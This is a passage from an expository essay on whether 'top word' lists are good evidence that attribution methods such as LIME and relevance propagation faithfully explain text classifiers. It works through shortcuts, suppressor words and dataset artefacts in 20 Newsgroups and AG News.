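The left-hand term rewards words that are common in the class, and the right-hand term rewards words that are relatively more common there than elsewhere. A small constant replaces $F$ when it is close to zero. In the running example, "said" occurs in 90% of the documents of every class, so $T = F$ and its score is 0. "Coach" occurs in 30 of 1,000 Sports documents and 10 of the 3,000 others. If those 10 are spread evenly across the other classes, $T$ is 0.03, $F$ is about 0.004 and "coach" scores 0.51.

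On the lung cancer papers, tf-idf ranked "patients" high, although the word does not help to tell one cancer from another. Relevance propagation and direct counting both gave more characteristic words, but "patients" still ranked fairly high under relevance propagation because its large tf-idf value made up for its small classifier weight. Horn and colleagues concluded that direct counting was the best way to explore a collection because it is fast and works on groups too small to train a classifier on. They recommended relevance propagation for understanding how a classifier reaches its decisions.

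A top-word check would probably have favoured counting too. But the counts do not involve the classifier, so they would be the same for any classifier. The list with the less topical word, "patients", was the faithful one, because the classifier did add a good deal to its lung cancer scores whenever that word occurred.

In a companion paper, *Discovering topics in text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) did without labels as well. They used a program to group *New York Times* snippets from one week in January 2017 by similarity, then counted the words in each group. Among more than 50 groups, one was clearly about Betsy DeVos's nomination as education secretary and another about an avalanche in Italy. They also warn that the frequency of the word "Tuesday" jumps every Tuesday, so it can look typical of any period that contains more Tuesdays than the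 period it is compared with. Counting can therefore produce an odd word entirely because of the data.

A fairer check would compare an attribution method's list with a count-based list from the same documents and examine the words on which they differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that researchers should test an explanation against a specific alternative, because some findings are large relative to chance but no larger than those from a network with random weights.

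### How far a pass should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. One starts from the odds that the method is faithful and multiplies them by a ratio of two pass rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unfaithful})}$$

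Suppose, using invented rates, that faithful methods pass the top-word check 90% of the time and unfaithful ones 80%, because most unfaithful methods also favour words that are typical of the documents. A faithful method is then only 9/8 times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one. Someone who began with even odds that a method is faithful should raise that probability to $0.9/(0.9+0.8)$, or about 53%, after a pass. After a failure, the probability falls to about 33%, because faithful methods fail 10% of the time and unfaithful ones 20%.

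| Faithful methods pass | Unfaithful methods pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |

The strength of a pass as evidence depends mostly on how often unfaithful methods also pass. Faithful methods pass equally often in the top two rows, but a pass is very weak evidence of faithfulness in one row and very strong evidence in the other. Experiments in which the decisive words are known in advance can measure how often faithful and unfaithful methods pass, but inspecting lists of top words can't.

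The bottom row could describe a classifier that relies heavily on shortcuts, such as e-mail addresses in newsgroup headers. A faithful method will often list odd words for such a classifier, while a method that favours topical words regardless of what the classifier uses will still produce a topical list, so a topical list is evidence against the method in this case.

Repeating the check on other datasets helps only a little. With a ratio of 9/8, it would take 19 passes in a row to get from even odds to 90%, even if the results were independent. They probably aren't, because a method that passes on AG News by favouring typical words will pass on the next news collection for the same reason.

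Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar argument about a newer kind of explanation. A natural language autoencoder turns a language model's internal activity into an English description, which is tested by having a second network reconstruct the activity from it. They argue that a description can pass this test even if it is wrong about what the activity does, as long as its wording lets the second network reconstruct the activity. They borrow a condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a belief is "sensitive" when the person would not hold it if it were false. Believing that an attribution method is faithful because it gives a topical list fails this condition whenever an unfaithful method would have given a topical list too.

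### Words that a classifier needs although they fit no class

So far, odd words in a faithful list have come from shortcuts, which at least predict the label. A classifier can also need a word that does not predict the label at all. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, derived the simplest case for brain recordings. One sensor picks up a signal together with some noise, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

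$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The label is the signal $z$, which is 1 or −1, and the noise $\eta$ is independent of it. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $z$, and $x_1$ is useful but noisy. The best model subtracts one from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + \eta) - \eta = z$$

This model is right every time. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a feature with no correlation to the label gets as large a weight as the feature that carries the signal. The weight can even be larger, as in another of the paper's examples, where the feature without class information needs twice the weight of the informative one. There, the correlation between the model's output and the label is 0.83 with the informative feature alone and 0.92 with both.

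The same thing can happen with words. Suppose half of all Sports articles and half of all Business articles end with the line "For more business, sports and world news, visit our site". Suppose also that "sports" appears once in the main text of every Sports article and never in the main text of a Business article, and that "visit" appears only in the closing line.

| Article | Count of "sports" | Count of "visit" | Difference |
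| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports, without the line | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports, with the line | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Business, without the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Business, with the line | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier that looks only at "sports" cannot tell the top row from the bottom one, so it gets at most 75% of the articles right. One that looks only at "visit" gets 50%, the same as guessing. One that subtracts the count of "visit" from the count of "sports" gets 100%. A faithful attribution method must therefore give "visit" a large negative score for Sports. If the researcher sorts words into two lists by sign, "visit" goes on the Business list. But "visit" is equally common in both classes, so its pointwise mutual information with either is zero, and a reader would mark its place on that list as a mistake.

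Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best weights are then in the proportion

$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor drops out of the model only if the noise is uncorrelated. Otherwise, the gradient assigns importance to it, as do methods that measure the loss of accuracy after removing or shuffling a feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and Shapley values among the other methods that do this.

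They regard this as a defect because they think a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. People use explanations, they argue, to learn about data and to check models against expert knowledge. By this standard, a non-zero score for "visit" is an error. If faithfulness means reporting what the classifier computes with, the score is correct. Both sides accept the calculation, so their disagreement is about the purpose of an explanation.

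The example also makes it less clear what it means for a classifier to use a word. Deleting only "visit" from a Business article makes the classifier misclassify it as Sports, but deleting the whole closing line doesn't change the classification, because that also removes one occurrence of "sports". Haufe and colleagues raise the same doubt about "using a feature" in their own two-feature example.

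As a remedy, they propose scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives the suppressor a score of zero. For the two kinds of article, this would keep "sports" and drop "visit". The list would look better, but it would omit a word without which the classifier gets one article in four wrong. The closing line is an invented example, though, and it is hard to say how often real news classifiers need such words.

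### Topical words that a classifier ignores

The reverse also happens, when a word goes with a class very reliably and the classifier makes no use of it. Suppose "Olympic" and "Games" always occur together in the training articles, equally often in each. A linear classifier then gets the same Sports score from any pair of weights with the same sum:

| Weight of "Olympic" | Weight of "Games" | Score when each occurs once |
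| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

The three classifiers make identical predictions on all articles like those in the training set. Which one a researcher gets depends on the training. If the training penalises the squares of the weights, it produces weights of 1 and 1, because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2+0^2$. If it penalises their absolute values, all three classifiers have the same penalty.

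In the classifier that gives "Olympic" a weight of 2 and "Games" a weight of 0, "Games" contributes nothing. An attribution method that lists "Games" and leaves out "Olympic" is wrong, but its list passes the check because both words are obviously about sport. Knowing more about sport wouldn't help a reader spot the error. To find it, someone has to change one word without the other or look at the weights. More generally, Madsen and colleagues point out that information can be present in a model's input or internal state without the model relying on it, and that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same text.

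Redundancy can also leave the right words off a list. For example, a network might output 1 for Sports if an article contains "Olympic" or "Games" or both. In an article with both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of zero, while Shapley values give each a half. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the result. It argues that such redundancy is common in neural networks and is one reason why several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If so, there may be no single correct list of the words a classifier used, even before anyone chooses an aggregation rule.

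### The argument against judging by plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that only someone who already understands a model can recognise a faithful explanation of it. If they are right, the top-word check does not test faithfulness. They also reject reference answers supplied by people, because an explanation should work for a classifier's mistakes as well as its successes, and a human answer describes what the classifier should have looked at. This objection applies particularly to precision at $k$, because a reference list for Sports contains the same human expectations as a reader's opinion, though it may look more objective.

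Jacovi and Goldberg give two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, a program learns from human explanations to write explanations for a model's decisions. Its output will sound convincing because it imitates human explanations, but it may not match how the model reached its decisions. In the second, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case of all.

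*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge people use to judge an explanation is independent of the model, so a measure based on it cannot reveal the model's inner workings. Readers know that "coach" belongs to Sports whichever classifier is under study, so they would give the same list the same score for every classifier.

Recent work mostly agrees. *Evaluating Explainability* and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, both recommend assessing plausibility separately from fidelity to the model. Haufe and colleagues are a little milder in an April 2026 revision of their paper. They call human judgement important but insufficient on its own, because an expert may accept a wrong explanation that sounds right, or reject a correct one because the model has found a pattern that people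 don't yet know about.

Other papers defend plausibility for different reasons. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats it as a precondition for understanding an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, keeps it as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and suggests that an explanation that makes sense in users' context may sometimes serve them better than one that follows the algorithm exactly, though it admits that this risks false explanations. These are reasons to want a plausible explanation, but they don't help determine whether a plausible explanation is true of the classifier.

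A better reply to Jacovi and Goldberg is that people can know something about a classifier without understanding it. A classifier that gets 90% of AG News right must be relying on something that differs between the classes, and individual words are enough to classify most articles correctly. If an attribution method then gives the same ten words for all four classes, something has very likely gone wrong, and one can tell this without knowing which words the classifier uses. But the argument only requires words that differ between the classes, so agency names would satisfy it as well as "coach" does.

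### Errors that the check does catch

The top-word check is most useful as a test of the program that computes the scores, because ordinary bugs in such programs often produce top words that look absurd.

If the label file numbers the classes from 1 and the program numbers them from 0, every list appears under the wrong heading. "Coach" and "season" appear under Business, and "profit" and "shares" under Sci/Tech. Each list still fits a single topic, so a reader can usually guess the cause at once.

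A wrong sign puts the words that count most strongly against Sports at the top of the Sports list. With two classes this swaps the lists, while with four it fills the Sports list with a mix of words from the other three topics.

Misaligned scores are harder to spot. Many networks add a special marker at the start of the text. If the program removes the marker from the words but not from the scores, each word gets the score of the word before it. In "the coach said", the score for "coach" goes to "said", and over thousands of articles the list fills up with words that tend to follow topical ones. Some of these words are topical themselves, so the error can look like a correct result. In the Phillips headline, which ends in "long jump gold", "gold" would get the score of "jump" and still look plausible.

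The earlier calculation can include such errors if the unfaithful methods are split into two groups. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being faithful, a 25% chance of favouring topical words whatever the classifier does, and a 25% chance of being a program with a gross error, which passes only 10% of the time. These numbers are again invented.

| | Before the check | Pass rate | After a pass | After a failure |
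| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 50% | 90% | 67% | 15% |
| Unfaithful but favours topical words | 25% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| Gross error in the program | 25% | 10% | 4% | 69% |

A pass almost rules out a gross error, but it is not evidence against the method that favours topical words, and raises that method's probability from 25% to 30%. After a failure, it makes sense to look for a bug before suspecting the classifier or the method. Nauta and colleagues say that reasonable-looking examples pass a first test of "face-validity", and on these numbers the check is quite a good first test. It is also quick, since anyone can glance at four lists in a minute.

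Some bugs don't show up in the word lists. If the program loads the wrong file and explains a different classifier trained on the same articles, its lists will probably look fine. An untrained network should give a bad list, but that would have to be tested.

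## Top words of newsgroup classifiers

Messages in 20 Newsgroups come with headers, signatures and quotations, so a classifier can often recognise a group without recognising its topic. Many top-word lists for this dataset therefore contain odd words, and researchers have drawn different conclusions from them.

### A network and a linear classifier with equal accuracy

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, list the top-word check as one of their contributions. They validate relevance propagation by compiling the representative words of a class. They removed the headers from the messages and trained two kinds of classifier to distinguish all twenty newsgroups.

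One classifier was a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between the classes. It used 70,631 lower-case words, each with a tf-idf value. The other was a convolutional neural network. It replaced each word with a ready-made embedding vector of 300 numbers and ran 800 filters along the text, each covering two neighbouring words at a time. Only each filter's strongest response went to the final layer. The linear classifier correctly classified 80.10% of the 7,532 test messages and the network 80.19%, a difference of about seven messages.

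To make a list for sci.space, they ran relevance propagation for that class on every test message, whatever its label, and took the thirty words with the highest scores. This amounts to pooling by the maximum, so a word needs only one very high score in one message. The network's lists began like this:

| Group | Ten highest-scoring words |
| --- | --- |
| sci.med | symptoms, treatments, medication, osteopathy, ulcers, sciatica, hypertension, herb, doctor, physician |
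| sci.space | spacecraft, orbit, NASA, Mars, moon, orbiting, Martian, orbital, shuttle, SMOS |
| comp.graphics | Graphics, raytracing, graphics, polygon, animation, Image, shaders, pixel, fractal, viewports |

The other 20 words in each list are much the same. "GRBs" (gamma-ray bursts) and "HPGL" (a language for plotters) both fit their newsgroups, though they might puzzle a reader. Merging words that differ only in capitalization or plural form would reduce the 30 entries for comp.graphics to 22.

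Some of the network's top words, such as "SMOS", never occurred in the training messages. The network can still respond to them because its embeddings come from other text and give related words similar vectors. In one message about space, "weightlessness" received credit in the network but had no weight in the linear classifier. Counting words in the training messages could not find such words, so they are slight evidence that the lists depend on the network. The evidence is not conclusive, because counting words in the labelled test messages could find them too.

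### "Pat", "henry" and "nicho"

The linear classifier's lists were less tidy. Arras and colleagues picked out four words:

| Word | Group | Place in list | Where the word occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "pat" | sci.space | 7th | In 16 groups, but 54.1% of its training occurrences are in sci.space |
| "henry" | sci.space | 13th | 79.1% of its 201 training occurrences are in sci.space |
| "nicho" | sci.space | 20th | In nine training messages, all in sci.space |
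| "she" | sci.med | 20th | 18 times in a single test message |

They call these words "semantically insignificant" and conclude that the network is, subjectively, better at identifying relevant words.

As a report on the linear classifier, however, the list is almost exactly right. Relevance propagation gives word $i$ the score

$$R_i = w_i\,x_i + \frac{b}{D}$$

where $b$ is the classifier's constant, or bias, and $D$ is the number of different words in the message. The first term is the word's exact contribution. The second shares out the constant equally, although no word is responsible for it.

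This equal share can mislead. If $b$ is −1 and a message has 100 different words, each word loses 0.01, and a word that added 0.004 to the score for sci.med appears to have lowered it by 0.006. Arras and colleagues criticise the linear classifier for counting "sickness" and "distress" against sci.med in one message, and the constant may partly explain this. It probably doesn't explain why "henry" is on the list, because the constant is usually negative in a classifier that separates one group from nineteen others, and a negative constant lowers the score of every word.

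So "henry" is implausible and faithful. It is also an excellent clue to the group, since about 159 of its 201 occurrences are in sci.space, which supplies roughly a twentieth of the messages. Computed from occurrences rather than documents, its pointwise mutual information with the group is about $\log_2(0.791/0.05) \approx 4.0$, close to the maximum of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ that "nicho" reaches. A class-association score would therefore rank both among the best words on the list, but both would count as mistakes if judged by a reader or against a reference list of space terms.

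"She" made the list for a different reason. It occurred 18 times in one message, which can turn a small weight into a large contribution even if the word has no strong link to medicine. Because contributions were pooled by their maximum, that one message was enough to put "she" on the list for the whole group. The contribution was real, but it describes that message better than it describes the classifier. Averaging over messages would probably have removed the word.

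The three names probably belong to people who posted often. Arras and colleagues deleted the headers but not the signatures or the quoted lines, where such names also appear. A classifier that relies on these names will do worse on texts about space from other sources, which is a good reason to prefer the network if it doesn't rely on them.

That is likely, but the lists can't establish it. The network's embeddings come from elsewhere and probably give "Henry" a vector much like those of other first names, and every word missing from the embedding vocabulary gets the same vector of zeros. Both make it harder for the network to learn who posts in which group. But a list of the thirty highest single scores would be just as free of names if the network relied slightly on names in many messages. The accuracy figures don't help either, because the test messages come from the same twenty groups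 and often, presumably, from the same people.

### Two methods that the lists could not tell apart

The journal version, by Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), adds lists from a second attribution method, sensitivity analysis. This method scores a word by the square of the gradient, so its scores are never negative and don't show whether a word counts for or against a class. In a linear classifier, a word's score is the square of its weight, so it is the same in every message.

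Arras and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the two methods' lists, but within single messages the methods' top words often differed. On 1,165 messages from the three groups, the two methods had the same top word for the network in 81.9% of cases, the same top two in 42.6% and the same top four in 4.0%.

They then compared the methods by deletion. They took the 4,963 test messages with at least 100 words, deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the embeddings to zero, and tracked the network's accuracy. They did this in three ways:

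1. In correctly classified messages, they began with the words that scored highest for the true class. Accuracy fell fastest with relevance propagation.
2. In misclassified messages, they began with the words that scored lowest for the true class. Accuracy rose most with relevance propagation. Sensitivity analysis did worse than deleting words at random, because its lowest scores mostly belong to words with no effect at all.
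3. In misclassified messages, they began with the words that scored highest for the wrong class the network had chosen. Relevance propagation again did best.

The deletion test is much better evidence for relevance propagation than the lists of top words are. Both methods did equally well on the top-word check, but the deletion test showed that one of them could not find the words that counted against a class. However, it tested how words were ranked within each message, not the pooled list of thirty. The researchers did not run it on the linear classifier because deleting a word has a different effect there, so the results would not be comparable.

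### The explanatory power index

To compare the two classifiers, Arras and colleagues devised a measure that they call the explanatory power index. For each test message, they add up the word vectors, each multiplied by the word's relevance score:

$$d = \sum_t R_t\,x_t$$

A second version gives each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector its own relevance score. For the linear classifier, $d$ is the list of all the words' relevance scores. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labels half of the messages using the labels of the most similar vectors in the other half. The index is its accuracy with the best number of neighbours, averaged over ten random splits.

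| Weights | Network's word vectors | Linear classifier's word list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance propagation, one score per vector component | 0.8076 | – |
| Relevance propagation, one score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Sensitivity analysis, one score per vector component | 0.7993 | – |
| Sensitivity analysis, one score per word | 0.7767 | 0.7837 |
| tf-idf, no classifier | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
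| Equal weights, no classifier | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

The paper concludes from scores of 0.8076 for the network and 0.7978 for the linear classifier that the network has more explanatory power and is more comprehensible to people. The difference is about one percentage point and is significant only at the 0.10 level. The network also leads only when each vector component is scored separately. A top-word list contains one score per word, and with that kind of scoring the linear classifier leads, 0.7978 to 0.7847.

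A more basic problem is that the relevance scores are for the class that the classifier predicted, so they can carry information about that prediction into the vector $d$. The best values in the table are all close to 80%, the accuracy of the classifiers, and the index may largely be measuring that accuracy again. The vectors weighted by tf-idf did not use the predictions, which probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.6816 and 0.8076. The experiment also had no human participants, so it is weak support for a claim about what people find comprehensible.

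### Header words as a discovery

Ribeiro and colleagues treated odd words differently. They trained a nonlinear support vector machine to separate the atheism group from the Christianity group, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME explained one of its predictions by words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting", which comes from a header line, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues note that removing the headers isn't enough, because the classifier then uses the names of prolific posters. Arras and colleagues found much the same with "henry".

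A blog post about the method, *LIME* (2016), repeats the exercise with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. With 500 trees, it reached 92.4% accuracy. "Posting" occurred in only two Christianity messages in the training set and only two in the test set. The shortcut therefore worked as well in testing as in training, so the accuracy figure did not reveal it.

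To find out how much the shortcuts mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity. They trained a second classifier on newsgroup messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Newsgroup messages | Web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion. Anyone choosing a classifier by its accuracy on the newsgroups would have wrongly picked the original.

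They then recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and asked them which classifier would do better in the real world. Each version of the study had 100 participants, who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words for each of six messages. People were good at finding the better classifier in all versions. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. They also did better when a program chose messages that covered many important words than when it chose messages at random.

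Comparing explanations of two classifiers is a fairer test of an attribution method than looking at one list, because the researchers knew from the web pages which classifier was worse. If a method returned topical words for any classifier, both explanations would have looked equally sensible, and people would have had to guess which classifier was worse. LIME helped people choose because it also showed words that looked bad.

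In a second study, people improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten words highlighted, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten new classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting fifty, producing 250 final classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With the well-chosen messages, people removed about 200 words on the way to each final classifier, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

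Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the people marking words didn't know that the web pages existed. Removing words that the classifier didn't use would have changed little, so LIME must have found a fair number that the classifier did use. However, the study didn't compare LIME with another attribution method, so it doesn't show whether LIME was better at finding these words than a simpler method.

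### The same words, two conclusions

Arras and colleagues count "henry" against the classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues do the same with "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues also count finding "Posting" as a success for LIME. Neither conclusion is unreasonable, but both assume that the attribution method is right.

This matters more for Arras and colleagues, because they used the lists to validate relevance propagation. They credited both the network and the method when the method returned topical words for the network, but blamed the classifier when it returned names for the linear classifier. They were right to, given the exact formula for linear classifiers, but this means that odd words could not have counted against the method. The network has no such formula, so the real support for the method there came from the deletion test. Ribeiro and colleagues relied less on how the words looked,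 because they had the web pages.

The view that odd words need not be errors is older than both papers. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2013) explains a classification by a minimal set of words. Removing all of these words changes the classifier's decision, while removing only some of them does not. Martens and Provost point out that such an explanation is always technically correct, since removing the words changes the class by definition. If it clashes with a user's intuition, they suggest showing the user a similar training text. Either that text's label makes sense and explains the decision, or it is wrong and shows what to correct in the training data.

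Martens and Provost applied their method to 20 Newsgroups after merging the groups into seven broad categories. The classifier put a message from the atheism group in the correct category because of "ico", "bibl", "moral", "god" and "believ" (words are cut down to their stems). The last four fit the category, but "ico" is probably part of an e-mail address. The classifier wrongly put a medical message about organ donation in the same category because of "god" and "believe". Martens and Provost also name "unm" and "umd", which look like the internet names of universities, as signs that the classifier may have learned accidental patterns in the training data.

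Martens and Provost also doubted that any single list of top words could explain a classifier. Their main data were 25,706 web pages, about half of them with adult content. The words with the largest weights looked sensible, and even "welcome" and "enter" made sense once they realised that many of the pages were entrance pages asking for the visitor's age. But for 100 pages that the classifier had labelled as adult, they needed a list of more than 2,000 top words to explain even half of the decisions. Newsgroup messages may be more uniform than these web pages. Still, a list of thirty words can be topical and faithful but account for only a small part of what a classifier does.

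### Lists before and after filtering

The scikit-learn developers found the same header words. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to their code, reports that "nntp", "posting" and "host" are among the most informative features for many classifiers. The change lets users remove headers, signatures and quoted text, and removing them noticeably lowers the accuracy of every classifier in the example. scikit-learn prints the five strongest words for each of four groups, with and without the removed text. A word's strength is its weight times its average value, so the attribution is exact in both cases.

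| Group | With headers, signatures and quotes | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| alt.atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| comp.graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| sci.space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| talk.religion.misc | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

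"Keith" and "caltech" come from the same address, and both disappear after filtering. But the atheism list also loses "god" and "atheists", and gains "don" (probably from "don't"), "say" and "post". By a strict count, two of its five words fitted the topic before filtering and only one does now. A top-word check would therefore give the atheism classifier a lower mark after filtering, even though the classifier is better founded and the attribution method is exact in both cases.

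*Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for the classifier-inspection library ELI5, goes through the same kind of clean-up step by step. Its linear classifier of four newsgroups is 89.1% accurate. The word with the largest weight for atheism is "mathew", followed by "keith" and then "atheism". "Pitt" ranks first for medicine and "rutgers" for Christianity, ahead of "doctor" and "church". Removing headers and signatures lowers the accuracy to 85.2%, which the tutorial calls "a great result" because the test is now fairer.

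The tutorial next filters out stop words, because the classifier now gives high weights to "do" and "my", which the tutorial says "doesn't look good". Accuracy rises to 87.1%, and switching to tf-idf values raises it to 89.3%. These changes are sensible, but removing "my" mainly makes the explanation look better, whereas the e-mail addresses removed earlier were a shortcut that would fail on other texts. ELI5 suggests that words like "my" may simply be more common in some groups.

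### "A nice-looking lie"

A second tutorial, ELI5's *TextExplainer*, applies LIME to a classifier that compresses each message to 100 numbers and then sorts it with a nonlinear support vector machine, so nobody can read a word's effect from the weights. The classifier gives a message about kidney stones a 99.5% probability of belonging in sci.med. The explanation highlights the words one would expect, but the tutorial asks how we can be sure that it isn't "just a nice-looking lie".

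The tutorial first deletes "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" from the message. The probability of sci.med falls to 37.6%, and Christianity becomes the most likely group at 41.4%. So the words matter, although deleting six other words as well would have made the test stronger. The tutorial also checks how well LIME's simple linear model predicts the classifier's output on new copies of the message with some words removed. The two agree on the most likely group for 98.6% of the copies, with more weight on copies close to the original. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match, is only 0.020.

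The tutorial then presents cases designed to make LIME fail. The first is a classifier that assigns a message to sci.med if the message contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME finds "medication" but misses the rule about length. The explanation looks reasonable for a medical message, but the poor fit shows that something is missing, with agreement down to 79% and a mismatch of 0.33.

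The second failure is harder to notice. This time the tutorial uses a real classifier, with 88% accuracy, that works from strings of four or five characters instead of whole words. Its weights are available, so the tutorial can compare LIME's explanation with the correct one. LIME highlights whole words, and the result "kind of makes sense on a first sight", but when ELI5 lets LIME remove single characters, only the first part of "medication" turns out to matter. Yet the word-based explanation had a mismatch of 0.020, the same as in the kidney-stone example with the first classifier, and an agreement of 92%. LIME had tested its linear model only on copies with whole words missing, and on those copies a classifier that uses character strings behaves much like one that uses words.

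## Top words of news article classifiers

Many AG News items show where they came from, although they have no e-mail headers. An agency's name often follows a city, as in "LONDON (Reuters) -", or appears twice, as in "(AFP) AFP -" for Agence France-Presse and "(AP) AP -" for the Associated Press. Weekdays are common because reporters usually mention when something happened. The texts also contain broken codes from web pages, such as "#39;" for an apostrophe and "quot;" for a quotation mark. In one item on Hugging Face, about the Philippines' response to a school siege in Russia, the quoted words "deepest sympathy" appear as "quot;deepest sympathy quot;".

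The stray text in a news item probably depends on the website that supplied it. A Business item in one copy of the dataset on Hugging Face contains "the nation #39;s airports", while a Reuters item in another copy there has a normal apostrophe in "Bush's" but backslashes where lines seem to have ended. If a website supplied mostly business news, its stray text predicts Business, and training will tend to make a classifier use it. A list of top words can therefore include "quot" or "Reuters" and still be faithful to the classifier.

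### Markup among the business words

Some of this debris clearly falls unevenly across the classes. Aghaebrahimian and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the words that best separate the classes, using only labelled texts and a chi-square test. These are some of the words they found:

| Class | Words |
| --- | --- |
| World | iraq, minister, president, prime, baghdad, iraqi, dig, palestinian, military |
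| Sports | dig, season, league, team, game, cup, night, coach, victory |
| Business | oil, stocks, prices, percent, quickinfo, target, profit, company, shares |
| Sci/Tech | microsoft, software, internet, space, music, computer, users, web, search |

Like pointwise mutual information, a chi-square test compares how often a word and a class occur together with chance. If one counts only whether a word occurs in a document, the usual formula is

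$$\chi^2 = \frac{N\,(AD-BC)^2}{(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)}$$

where $A$ is the number of documents in the class that contain the word, $B$ is the number in other classes that contain it, $C$ and $D$ are the corresponding numbers of documents without it, and $N$ is the total. In the running example with 1,000 documents per class, "said" scores 0 and "coach" scores 53.9. A scrap of markup that occurs in only 20 Business documents and nowhere else would score 60.3 and so rank above "coach".

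"Quickinfo" and "target" appear to come from links to share prices. In Hugging Face's *ray summit classy*, a Business item about Nortel Networks contains a Reuters link ending in "target=/stocks/quickinfo/fullquote". The link also contains "stocks", so part of that word's high score may come from markup too. Readers are unlikely to notice this from the list, because "stocks" fits the Business topic.

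"Dig" is probably a placeholder for digits. It can appear on two lists because the formula squares the difference, so a word also scores highly if it is unusually rare in a class. Sports reports contain many scores, and World reports may contain fewer numbers than the rest.

Apart from these few entries, the words in the lists are topical. Simply counting words usually produces topical lists too, so on this dataset, finding "microsoft" and "software" at the top of a Sci/Tech list is very weak evidence that an attribution method works.

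News agency names are less closely tied to one class. "Reuters" is among the top 50 tokens for World, Sports and Sci/Tech in Hou and Castanon's lists, whose weighting favours words rare in Wikipedia. A word that counts strongly against Business makes the other three classes more likely, so this need not be an error.

Words that fit the topic can also cause errors. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) examined a version of the language model BERT that classified 93% of the AG News test items correctly, and grouped the test items to find kinds of text on which the model fails. One group contained 45 Business items, such as "British grocer Tesco sees group sales rise 12.0-percent", and the model labelled all of them World. The paper suggests that the model may assign any text with a country name to World. Replacing "British" with "large" would be one way to test this guess.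 If it is correct, a faithful list of top words for World should include "British", and readers would accept it without realising that it causes errors in business news.

### Two rule-based classifiers with conflicting lists

The "nasa" example from *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* belongs to a larger comparison. Shende, Helin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, studied a classifier called a Tsetlin machine, which decides by a vote of rules. Each rule lists words that must be present and words that must be absent. If $c_k$ is 1 when rule $k$ applies to an article and 0 otherwise, the total vote for class $i$ is

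$$v_i = \sum_k w_{ik}\,c_k$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the rule's weight for that class, which may be negative. The class with the highest total wins.

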